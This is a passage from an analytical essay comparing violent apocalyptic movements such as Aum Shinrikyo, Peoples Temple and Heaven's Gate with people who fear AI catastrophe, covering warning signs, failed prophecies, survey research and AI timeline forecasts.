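On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were about to rule in a land dispute involving the group. Seven people had died by the time Wessinger wrote in 2000, and about 600 were injured. The judges were part of the outside world that Hall emphasizes, but a civil case over land is very mild opposition. The police were not pursuing Aum either, because they suspected a local salesman whose own wife was in a coma from the gas. Wessinger blames a lack of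 police monitoring for much of what Aum was able to do.

Pressure from the authorities mattered most at the end. On 1 January 1995, a national newspaper linked the Matsumoto attack to a gas leak near Aum's headquarters. In mid-March, police told journalists that 2,000 officers would raid the headquarters on 20 March. Aum had members in the armed forces and could easily have learned of the plan. That morning, five members released nerve gas on Tokyo subway trains that were due to meet at a station near National Police Agency headquarters. As of 2000, the count was 12 dead and more than 5,000 injured. The attack delayed the raid by two days.

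Aum attacked that morning because it expected a police raid. Most religious groups could survive a police search, but one would have ended Aum because its members had been killing people for six years. Japanese police later concluded that Aum members had killed 31 people by March 1995. Hall's sequence ends with believers choosing death over surrender, but Asahara hid in a secret compartment at the headquarters until police found him in May.

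### Groups that turned mostly on themselves

Peoples Temple fits Hall's sequence much better. Jim Jones founded it in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially integrated church, and in the 1970s he moved much of it to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Former members and relatives campaigned against him and drew press coverage. In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate. When some residents left with him, Jones's followers shot at the group, killing Ryan and four others. Later that day 909 people died at Jonestown. Jones called it "revolutionary suicide", but that term does not fit the 294 victims under 19 or the adults whom his staff had drugged or confined.

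Jonestown was in trouble before Ryan arrived. Jones was addicted to drugs and often incoherent, and he had made residents rehearse a mass suicide. *Violence and New Religious Movements*, an article comparing Jonestown with Aum, proposes combining the two explanations. It argues that the key factors are the pressure members perceive and cognitive dissonance, the distress people feel when events contradict their beliefs. This is plausible but hard to test because, as the article acknowledges, researchers struggle to separate real from imagined pressure when many of the people who felt it are dead.

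Jonestown also shows how much people's willingness to leave a group depends on what they would lose by leaving. Most of those who chose to leave were white people with money and contacts in the United States. Many black residents had neither and did not want to return to the segregated poverty they had escaped.

The Solar Temple's leaders, Luc Jouret and Joseph Di Mambro, at first taught that a chosen few would survive an ecological catastrophe. In the early 1990s both men lost credibility. A Canadian court convicted Jouret of a minor weapons offence, which ended his career as a popular New Age lecturer. Di Mambro's son discovered that the spirits who appeared at ceremonies were stage effects, and told other members. Some left and wanted their money back. Di Mambro was also seriously ill. The leaders then shifted from teaching survival on earth to teaching escape from it. Between 1994 and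 1997, 74 people died in a series of murders and suicides. The dead included the engineer responsible for the stage effects and his family.

Jouret's group faced real but modest outside opposition. He received a $1,000 fine and a year of unsupervised probation, which would have done little harm to the group if it had not depended on his reputation.

Members of Heaven's Gate believed that a spacecraft would take them to a higher level of existence, and that only their leader, Marshall Applewhite, could get them there. His co-leader had died of cancer in 1985. By the 1990s Applewhite believed that he was dying of cancer too, although his autopsy found no cancer. He had no successor, so in the group's belief his death would have left them no way to reach the higher level. In March 1997 he and 38 of his followers killed themselves. They attacked nobody else, and no authority was threatening them.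 Wessinger notes that they remembered hostile press coverage as persecution, but that coverage dated from the 1970s.

The Ugandan movement also seems to have collapsed from within. When the world did not end at the close of 1999, members demanded their donations back from its leaders. Some who complained disappeared, and hundreds of others died in March 2000. About 780 people died in all. Walliss warns that the evidence is patchy.

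Walliss observes that all but one of the leaders he studied were ill, or thought they were, before the final violence. This suggests that a leader's illness may contribute to violence, but founders of peaceful religious movements also grow old and fall ill, and Walliss has no count of those cases. His explanation is most convincing where doctrine made the leader irreplaceable, as in Heaven's Gate, because the leader's illness then threatened every member's salvation.

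### The Canadian warning signs

Canada's intelligence agency tried to turn cases like these into a checklist. *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which the agency first issued in December 1999, lists five early warning signs:

- more illegal activity, especially buying weapons
- humiliation, such as a failed prophecy or a leader's arrest on a minor charge
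- a move to a rural area
- increasingly violent rhetoric
- a struggle over the leadership, including doubts about the leader's health

The Solar Temple showed nearly all of these signs, and the agency uses it as the main example. But the signs were drawn from violent groups, so the harder test is how often they appear in groups that never hurt anyone.

Humiliation does not reliably distinguish violent groups from peaceful ones. Chen Tao, a group that attracted reporters to Garland, Texas, in 1998, shared many traits with the violent groups. Its members expected a catastrophe, believed in reincarnation and thought that devils possessed 90% of people in East Asia. When their leader's prophecy failed in front of television cameras, they responded peacefully. Wessinger partly credits local police and reporters, who treated the group with respect.

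Moving to the countryside is no better as a warning sign. Hall notes that religious groups have often migrated to escape persecution, and he describes a type of pacifist sect that withdraws from the world because its members think they have already escaped the world's destruction. Leadership struggles are common too, since every founder ages. Buying weapons illegally is much rarer and more specific, but looking for it would have missed Heaven's Gate. The agency says that illegal buying increased before the confrontation at Waco, but even this example is doubtful, because Wessinger found no conclusive evidence that the Branch Davidians' weapons were illegal.

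The rarity of violent groups makes the problem worse. The agency cites an estimate of 1,200 active cults worldwide, about 400 of which expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. Nobody knows how accurate that is, but it is good enough for a rough calculation. The six groups that opened this section would be 1.5% of 400, and their violence was spread over more than 20 years. If the checklist flagged all six and wrongly flagged only one in ten of the rest, the police would have about 45 groups to watch, 39 of them harmless. Treating those 39 as dangerous could also do harm, since a heavy-handed investigation is one of the pressures that make a fragile group worse.

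Whitsel (2000), in *Catastrophic New Age Groups and Public Order*, describes most apocalyptic groups as passive towards outsiders but still wants police to monitor them. *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2009) says that lists of risk factors cannot yet predict which groups will become violent. False alarms were common even before Jonestown. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* says that the allegations made in the early 1970s were largely unfounded.

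Wessinger has a longer list of worrying traits and insists that it is not a prediction. It improves on the Canadian list by including reassuring traits as well. She worries less about a group that answers questions openly, takes part in local life and still wants to convert outsiders. She worries more when a group gives up on converting anyone. Such a group may have decided that everyone else is lost. Aum gave up after the election, and Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate also turned inward before the deaths.

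### What carries over to people who fear AI

People who fear AI catastrophe have no leader like Asahara. The best-known among them disagree widely about the odds and about what to do. Dario Amodei, for example, runs a company that builds the technology others want to stop. Nobody relies on any one of them as the only route to safety, so the crises that Walliss describes would do less harm. If a prominent researcher turned out to be a fraud, admirers might be upset, but the arguments about AI would be no stronger or weaker.

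Most of these people would lose almost nothing by giving up the belief. A voter who tells a pollster that extinction is likely, for example, hasn't joined a group and can change her mind freely. Leaving is harder for someone whose job, friends and home all come through the same circle of worried people. It is still much easier than it was in Jonestown, where residents had given up their property and were living in a jungle, or in Aum, where members drugged and imprisoned people who tried to leave.

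Aum's leaders treated doubt as an illness and killed defectors. Disagreement about AI risk mostly takes place in public, and people can leave an organization in open protest without being shunned. Evan Hubinger, for instance, publicly backed Jacob Coxon's parting attack on the industry and kept a senior job at Anthropic. Aum seems very unlikely to have tolerated anything similar, though one example cannot show how every small group treats its dissenters.

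Aum Shinrikyo and AI doom belief differ most on killing. Asahara taught that murder helped the victim and that only he could decide when it was needed. AI doom belief is a forecast and includes no teaching about whom it is right to kill. A believer could still argue that the stakes justify violence, but would have to persuade people on the merits, since nobody has the authority to declare the argument true.

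Wessinger's typology only partly fits people who fear AI. Her assaulted and fragile types describe bounded groups, which have members, a shared goal and usually a leader and a home. Most people who fear AI belong to no such group. Her revolutionary type can include loose movements, such as the one the Freemen belonged to, which had many preachers and no single leader. But it applies only where the shared beliefs call for violence, and a forecast of extinction does not. The typology also explains little about people who act alone, as investigators allege the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home did.

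This research would apply to a small, closed group of people worried about AI, especially one whose members lived together and deferred to one person. Its members' estimates of the chance of extinction would be a poor guide to the risk of violence. An observer would learn more from whether members could leave safely, could contradict the leader, and still thought outsiders worth persuading.

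## Does it matter whether believers want to hasten the end or prevent it?

People who expect a catastrophe can wait for it, or try to survive, hasten or avert it. Aum Shinrikyo's leader predicted disaster throughout, but his followers went from trying to prevent it to trying to bring it on.

### Waiting, surviving, hastening and averting

Many believers simply wait for the end. Premillennial Dispensationalism, the most popular form of prophecy among evangelical Christians, teaches that God has already fixed the course of history. Wojcik (2011) explains in *Avertive Apocalypticism* that Dispensationalists think people cannot prevent the world's destruction, and that they often regard Middle East peace efforts as heresy. This waiting can last for generations. Meggitt, in *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”*, recalls a student who proudly expected the world to end in his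 lifetime, as his father and grandfather had expected in theirs.

Other believers prepare to survive. In the 1980s the Church Universal and Triumphant, Elizabeth Clare Prophet's movement, bought thousands of acres in Montana, and its members built fallout shelters there. Prophet named 15 March 1990 as one possible date for a nuclear attack. Members stored hundreds of tons of food, and some spent that night underground in prayer. They also hoped their prayers would prevent the attack. Survivalists, or "preppers", prepare for catastrophe too, but without the theology. According to CenSAMM, a research centre that Meggitt helped to found, they fear terrorism, climate change and nuclear war.

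The Islamic State is an example of a group that wanted to hasten the end of the world. According to Bryan County News' *Apocalypse when?*, its members justified horrific violence by their belief that they had a crucial part in bringing it about. The journalist Graeme Wood, quoted in the article, wrote that much of what the group did looked nonsensical unless one took this commitment seriously.

The Harmonic Convergence of August 1987 was an attempt to prevent catastrophe. Its promoter, José Argüelles, taught that the world would enter a cycle of destruction unless 144,000 people gathered at sacred places. Tens of thousands went to Stonehenge, the Great Pyramid and other sites to chant and meditate. Wojcik describes a smaller effort in 2008, when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator, would create black holes that would destroy the planet. They asked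 others online to pray and hold ceremonies to protect the Earth. Like many people who now fear AI, they believed that scientists were building a machine that could kill everyone.

### Passive and active belief

The historian Richard Landes sorts apocalyptic believers by what they expect and by who they think will bring it about. "Cataclysmic" believers expect vast destruction, while "transformative" believers expect a more peaceful passage to a better world. Passive believers leave the change to God or nature, and active believers think they must bring it about themselves. In *On the Dangers of Ignoring Apocalyptic Icebergs, Y1K and Y2K* (2016), Landes says the most dangerous are active cataclysmic believers, who think they must "destroy the world to save it". In *Apocalyptic Millenial Movements are Winning the War for Minds*, he blames such movements for tens of millions of deaths, often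 among their own people.

Believers who want to hasten the end have more reason to kill on a large scale, because the destruction is part of their plan. If they think the old world must perish before a better one can begin, they have little reason to spare bystanders and no reason to stop before the end arrives. Someone trying to avert a catastrophe wants to prevent mass death, and so has a reason to concentrate on whoever or whatever seems to be causing the danger, which may be a single official or building. This motive should also fade if the danger does. After Prophet's dates passed without disaster, at least half of the 3,000 to 4,000 members who had moved to Montana left. Some were disillusioned and some needed jobs, but others left because they believed the threat of nuclear war was over.

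Active belief can also be peaceful. Landes's main example is the Peace of God, a movement in France that reached its height in 1033, a thousand years after the death of Christ. Crowds gathered in open fields, and lords swore to give up private killing. Apocalyptic hope reduced violence for a time, though the oaths soon failed.

Groups don't always stay passive, either. In 1009 the caliph in Cairo destroyed the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. A rumour spread in Europe that Jews had encouraged him, and Christians who had been waiting for God to act began attacking Jewish communities. First Things' *Varieties of Apocalypse*, a summary of Landes's book *Heaven on Earth*, adds that disappointment can make a passive group active or an active group passive.

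Other medievalists have long disputed how much the year 1000 meant to people at the time. Landes replies that the clergy who wrote the surviving records disapproved of apocalyptic belief and left most of it out. They may have, but if the lack of apocalyptic belief in the records counts as evidence that the clergy suppressed it, little could count against the theory. The claim about active cataclysmic movements is also partly circular, because Landes puts a movement in that category if its members set out to destroy, and we would expect such people to kill.

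People who try to avert the cataclysm have no obvious place in this scheme, because they are active but work against it happening. Wojcik notes that Landes uses a separate term for beliefs about averting catastrophe, "Ninevite", after the city that God spared in the Book of Jonah because its people repented.

### What Billet and colleagues found

The best data on how these differences affect attitudes come from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, a paper by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in March 2026. They developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered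 their hypotheses and analysis for the survey in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five dimensions of belief:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

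Felton (2026), *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, reports that 28.9% of the American sample thought the world would end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely to expect a divine cause and to see the end as good. Nonreligious people scored lowest on both, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause a catastrophe.

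Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support "extreme action" against it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were readier to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action, which fits with waiting for the end.

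Accounts of the study differ over whether belief in a human cause also predicted support for extreme action. Petrova links this belief only to perceived severity, while Felton reports that it also predicted support for extreme action. *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, says that people who thought the end was both near and caused by humans were more likely to support such action. It also says that people who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic government intervention.

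"Extreme action" in the survey mostly meant acts of government. Felton quotes the three measures that Billet and colleagues listed: spending 10% of US gross domestic product on the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". Only a government could do the first two. The third could involve a great deal of violence, but none of the three describes a private person attacking a scientist or an office, and agreeing with a survey statement is not an offer to take part. The results are therefore not direct evidence of which believers would become violent themselves.

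People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against it. This does not easily fit any simple theory of the four stances. Billet and colleagues checked whether religious fundamentalism or a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories accounted for the finding, but neither did, and they could not explain it. Perhaps some people who look forward to the end like drastic measures of any kind.

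StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the beliefs explained a modest part of the variation in people's answers, roughly 15% for how severe they thought the risks were and 16% for how much risk they would tolerate. The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) lists AI among the risks, but the survey grouped AI with disinformation in the technological category. With five categories, only about 280 people would have answered questions about the technological one.

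The Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan reports on another American study, in which people with an apocalyptic mindset, meaning extremely negative beliefs about society's future, were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. The two results are compatible, because a person can want the government to do something drastic and still think voting is pointless. That combination is more worrying than either attitude alone, but neither study tested whether it leads to violence.

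### Are people who want to prevent the end safer?

Believers who want to prevent a catastrophe can be at least as dangerous as those who want to hasten it. The worst example is the Holocaust, which Wessinger classes as avertive because the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy Germans unless Germans killed them first. The threat was imaginary, and the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* encouraged belief in it. That belief allowed people committing mass murder to think of themselves as defending their families.

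The Nazi case shows that a defensive motive won't keep violence small if believers decide that an entire people is the source of the danger. It doesn't show that averting is generally as dangerous as hastening, because the Nazis also expected a perfect society to follow the killing, and they controlled a powerful state. Wojcik similarly warns that avertive beliefs may lead to violence when they divide the world into good and evil and condemn others "who must be destroyed". He calls for more research on when this happens. Nobody appears to have compared rates of violence among averters and hasteners.

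Defence is also an unusually persuasive motive. Most people would reject killing strangers to speed up the end of the world, but they accept that force may be justified to save a life. Ordinary morality allows this only when the threat is immediate, there is no gentler way to stop it, and the force is in proportion to the harm.

The requirement that violence be proportionate to the harm it prevents is very hard to apply when that harm is human extinction. There are about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average. Anyone who reasons only from such calculations could justify killing for a very small chance of preventing extinction, and counting future generations can make the number of lives at stake arbitrarily large.

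The same arithmetic can count against violence. An attack might discredit people who are trying to reduce the danger, or drive the work they oppose into secrecy. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, besides the people it killed. Nobody can estimate such tiny effects well enough to know whether the benefit or the harm is larger. The usual limits on defensive force are useful because they don't depend on that estimate. A forecast of disaster within ten years is not an immediate threat, and law and persuasion remain available in the meantime.

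Averters may also not stop once the danger recedes, because they may never agree that it has. When no nuclear war came, Prophet told her followers that their prayers and shelters had prevented it. Weakening belief can also be dangerous. Meggitt points out that apocalyptic groups are often most violent when belief is fading and members have begun to leave, as happened in the Solar Temple.

Some violent people combine two stances. James Madison University's *Dr. Flannery publishes book on understanding terrorism* (2015) gives Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, as a secular example of radical apocalypticism. Kaczynski, who killed three people, wanted to hasten the collapse of industrial society to prevent a later collapse that he thought would be even worse. Other attackers fit none of the four stances. Peden, in *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, describes people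 who see the world as meaningless and treat the spectacle of violence as an end in itself.

Most attempts to avert catastrophe, however, are ordinary politics. Among these, Wojcik includes secular warnings such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on pesticides, and Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, on nuclear war, which were written to persuade people to act before it was too late. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, defends climate activists who use the idea of apocalypse in this way.

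### Fearing AI and welcoming it

People who campaign, do research or lobby because they fear AI catastrophe are averters. By Billet's dimensions, they expect an end that is fairly near, bad and caused by humans. People with such beliefs would be expected to see the risk as severe and perhaps to support strong government action, which most campaigners openly ask for. But the many voters who consider extinction likely and don't rank AI as an important issue are waiting, since they are not trying to avert anything.

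The clearest alleged case of violence by someone trying to prevent a catastrophe is the attack on Sam Altman's home. If the allegations are true, the man chose a particular person and company, as the theory predicts, but by threatening OpenAI's headquarters he also threatened many people with no say in what the company builds.

A few people, by contrast, would welcome AI replacing humans. Hans Moravec, one of the technologists Robert Geraci studied, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and expected them to take over from us. This is closer to wanting to hasten the end, but Moravec imagined a succession of generations rather than a massacre. Anyone who wants machines to take over can also pursue that legally by helping to build them, so has no need to attack anybody.

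No known attack has come from someone who wanted AI to replace humanity. That is weak evidence that the view is harmless, because so few people hold it. Even among people who fear extinction from AI, alleged attackers are so rare that a group of a few thousand could be many times more prone to violence and still have produced no attackers.

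## Does a near date for the end make violence more likely?

Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe may behave differently if it seems two years away rather than thirty. Elections, research and treaties all take time, so a short deadline can make them look useless. Delay also feels worse, because a slow year uses up half the time left instead of a small fraction of it.

A near end should also make punishment less frightening. Suppose an attacker would face 20 years in prison. If he is certain that everyone will die in two years, he expects to serve only those two. If he gives that outcome a 50% chance, he should expect to serve 11 years on average, and at 10%, about 18. Few people do such sums before committing a crime, but the example shows that a near date greatly weakens the threat of prison only for someone who is confident in it.

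A near date can also discourage violence. Someone who trusts God to act within days has no reason to act first, and someone who expects to live only two more years may want to spend them with family. A near date also leaves less time to organize. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, began work on its weapons about five years before the Tokyo attack.

In Matthew Billet's survey, people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action, but mostly action by governments. The history of failed predictions is better evidence of what believers do themselves.

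### Exact, vague and moving dates

An exact date concentrates excitement on one day, and believers then have to explain why nothing happened. A prediction that the end will come "soon" never clearly fails, so a family can go on expecting it for generations.

Other groups keep moving the date. Leland Jensen, who led a breakaway Baha'i group, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Jehovah's Witnesses have changed their calculations several times since the late 19th century. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, divides these changes into four periods and argues that the Witnesses do not think of prophecy as a prediction that can simply fail. The Witnesses have expected the end for more than a century without becoming violent, and they refuse military service.

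### Four predictions that failed

The Millerites expected Christ to return on a set date and did not attack their neighbours, though mobs attacked some of their meetings. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of Americans waited for that day, and some farmers left their crops in the fields. Afterwards many Millerites gave up the belief. Others decided that the date was right but that they had misunderstood the event, and some of them went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

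Chen Tao's leader, Hon-Ming Chen, predicted that God would appear on television across North America on 25 March 1998 and arrive in person at Chen's house in Texas six days later. When God did not arrive, Chen offered to let the crowd stone or crucify him, but nobody accepted.

Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster in California, announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011. He had already made a failed prediction for 1994. Some of his listeners left their jobs or spent their savings on advertisements. When the day passed, Camping said the world would end in October instead, and the following year he called his date-setting sinful. His followers are not known to have attacked outsiders.

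The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God had the worst outcome. Its leaders in Uganda predicted that the world would end at the close of 1999, then moved the date to 17 March 2000. Hundreds of members died that day in a fire at the movement's church, and police later found hundreds more bodies at its other properties.

All four groups had an exact date, so the date alone cannot explain why only one of them ended in mass killing. Most Millerites and most of Camping's listeners lived in their own homes, among people who did not share the belief. The Ugandan leaders controlled a closed community, held its members' property and faced demands to return it. Chen Tao fits this contrast less well, because its members had followed Chen from Taiwan and lived close together. But Chen invited reporters in and took the blame himself.

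The timing of the Ugandan deaths also suggests that the time after a failed date can be more dangerous than the time before it. In her foreword to Wessinger's book, the conflict researcher Jayne Docherty writes that millennialism "is not driven by dates on a calendar". Most of these cases fit that claim, though a date can still determine when a group faces its crisis.

### The FBI's warning about the year 2000

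Believers of many kinds fixed on the year 2000. In November 1999 the FBI's *Project Megiddo* warned American police that extremists might mark the date with violence. The FBI thought its urgency could lead new secret groups to form, and reported that some extremists were acquiring weapons and surveying possible targets. It had found "very few indications of specific threats", but said this was to be expected when individuals and small groups acted on their own. It concluded that violence was "just as likely to occur as not". In press coverage of the report, Associated Press' *Y2K Violence Threat Real* (1999) used a stronger phrase, that the threat was "very real".

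The wave of domestic attacks did not come. The FBI's *Terrorism in the United States 1999* (2000) counted ten terrorist incidents that year, twice as many as in 1998. Single-issue extremists committed eight of them, and lone right-wing extremists committed the other two. The most serious threat came from abroad. The authorities prevented what the FBI called an apparent international plot to attack American sites during the millennium celebrations. The plotters presumably chose the date for its crowds and symbolism, not because they thought the world would end on it.

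These figures stop at the end of 1999, and police vigilance may have prevented some attacks. One quiet New Year also cannot disprove a forecast of even odds, especially one that did not specify how many attacks to expect or how serious they would be. But there was already reason to doubt the warning. In *Militias and Millenarians*, Gorka checked two databases of terrorist attacks and found that cults had very rarely attacked outsiders. Gorka also argued that most American militias were preparing for a collapse they expected the government or somebody else to start, so a near date was a reason for them to store food and weapons and wait.

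The warning also drew protests from Christian conservative groups, according to a January 2000 *Washington Post* report listed by CESNUR, a research centre that studies new religions.

### What happens to believers when a prophecy fails?

For decades, many scholars based their answer on one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said that flying saucers would rescue the believers before it came. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

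No saucers came. According to the book, Martin then announced that her group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger and his colleagues argued that committed believers who support one another try to ease the distress of a failed prophecy by winning converts. If this were the usual reaction, every missed deadline would make a movement more fervent and perhaps more dangerous.

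*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' newly unsealed notes to show that the book misdescribes the group both before and after the date. Members were already recruiting before the date. Charles Laughead, a university doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had written to editors about the flood. According to the book, nobody published his announcement, but a magazine printed it in September 1954. The notes also describe members working hard to persuade teenage boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

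The group dissolved soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. She taught for decades under another name. Later followers compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, and Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in them.

The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. Martin had told Riecken that he was God's favourite son, and members looked to him for guidance. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead, who had just lost his job over his beliefs, answered that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this.

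Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false, which is a little too strong. Some members kept their faith for several days, and there is no record that Laughead ever formally recanted. He and Martin also continued to believe in messages from space. Kelly sets this aside because Festinger's claim was about the specific prophecy, which is fair when testing the book. But the wider belief may matter more for the risk of violence, since a person can give up a date and keep the outlook that made it plausible.

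Festinger's general theory does not depend on the Martin case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, 2026) notes that Festinger never said believers would always become more committed, or stay more committed, and points to thousands of later experiments. In one from 1975, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed more strongly that he was. A large replication in 2024 had mixed results. People who wrote essays against their own views shifted towards what they had written, but having a choice about writing the essay made no difference, although the theory says it should. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones dispute the result on choice because even the participants who were supposed to have little choice felt that they had some.

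Experiments like these can show that a person sometimes clings harder to a belief after seeing evidence against it, but not that movements usually survive a failed prophecy or respond by recruiting. In a 1962 study, the psychologists Hardyck and Braden found that members of a Pentecostal group mostly kept their belief after its prophecy failed, but did not try harder to win converts. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced recruiting.

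*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) reviews the published cases and finds that groups most often end after a prophecy fails. Scholars had thought survival was normal partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study. One influential review used five groups as examples of survival, but two had collapsed immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Groups whose prophecies came from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

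This is mostly reassuring about violence, because a group that has broken up cannot act together. But leaders with a lot to lose may try to stop the break-up, as they did in Uganda.

### When do forecasters expect powerful AI?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The best-known are from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write it, had already been making such forecasts for years.

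The table shows how their medians changed, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms top human experts) will have arrived.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
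| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates then moved closer again. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They had changed their minds largely because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI.

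Others also came to expect advanced AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind partly because he had watched AI solve famous problems in mathematics.

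Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

None of these is a date for human extinction. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo rejected the suggestion that everyone would probably be dead within a couple of years. He said instead that people would probably lose control of AI within that time unless the companies slowed down substantially. That condition means people could still change the outcome by lawful means such as regulation.

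### Do people remember the odds or the year?

Forecasts like these should create less pressure than a prophet's date. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% thinks there will most likely be time after 2029 for politics and research, and that they would have to serve any prison sentence they received. Forecasters who publish their errors also give their followers an example of changing one's mind.

But a forecast stated as a probability can survive a missed date. If 2027 passes quietly, a person who gave it a 60% chance can reasonably keep the same general view and choose a later year. The belief also rests on public evidence rather than one person's revelations, so a missed date is unlikely to end it as it ended Martin's group. AI timelines can therefore act like a date that keeps moving, and keep people feeling that time is short for many years. Revision doesn't always relieve the pressure, since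 anyone who treated the AI Futures Project's forecasts as a deadline would have felt it come much closer during 2026.

Many people may never learn the odds. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had implied it was confident about 2027. One headline said that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity that year. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but even Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out. The authors share the blame, since they put the year in the title and headlined their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

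These examples show what journalists and forecasters wrote, which may differ from what readers remember. A proper test would show people a full forecast and ask them a month later what they remember of it.

The link to violence is even less certain. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home allegedly wrote that the world was "close to midnight", which conveys urgency but gives no year or odds. One message cannot show whether he would have acted differently if he had expected catastrophe later. To find out whether expecting catastrophe soon makes people more willing to use violence, researchers would have to ask the same people about both. No survey of people worried about AI appears to have done so.

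## How does a feared catastrophe come to have human enemies?

Someone who expects a catastrophe has no reason to attack anyone unless particular people seem to be causing it. If the catastrophe were an asteroid strike, for example, nobody would be to blame. To think it acceptable to harm the people who seem responsible, a believer must also decide that they are doing wrong and that the usual rule against hurting people no longer protects them.

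Someone can cause harm without deserving blame. A driver who skids on hidden ice and kills a pedestrian may have done nothing wrong, but would be guilty if he had been racing. People mostly blame those who meant to do what they did, could have done otherwise and understood the consequences. This matters for AI because several of the people building it have said publicly that it might kill everyone, so others may conclude that they understand the consequences.

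### Good against evil

The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed militants from several religions for *Terror in the Mind of God* (2000). Many saw themselves as soldiers in what he called a cosmic war, a battle between good and evil that lies behind ordinary politics. This way of dividing the world, known as dualism, leaves little room for the kind of compromise that can settle a territorial dispute, because believers see their enemy as evil.

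Juergensmeyer argued that people are most likely to see a worldly conflict as a cosmic war under three conditions: they feel they are defending their basic identity and dignity, they find defeat unthinkable, and they see no way to win by ordinary means. Anyone who expects human extinction will find defeat unthinkable. The other two conditions vary much more from person to person. For example, most people who fear AI still think that laws or research could help.

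Juergensmeyer chose people involved in violence, so his interviews can't show how many peaceful believers think the same way, though many do. The Salvation Army, for example, has had ranks, uniforms and a newspaper called *The War Cry* since the 19th century, but its enemy is sin, and it runs homeless shelters. Talk of war between good and evil becomes more worrying when the speaker identifies evil with particular people.

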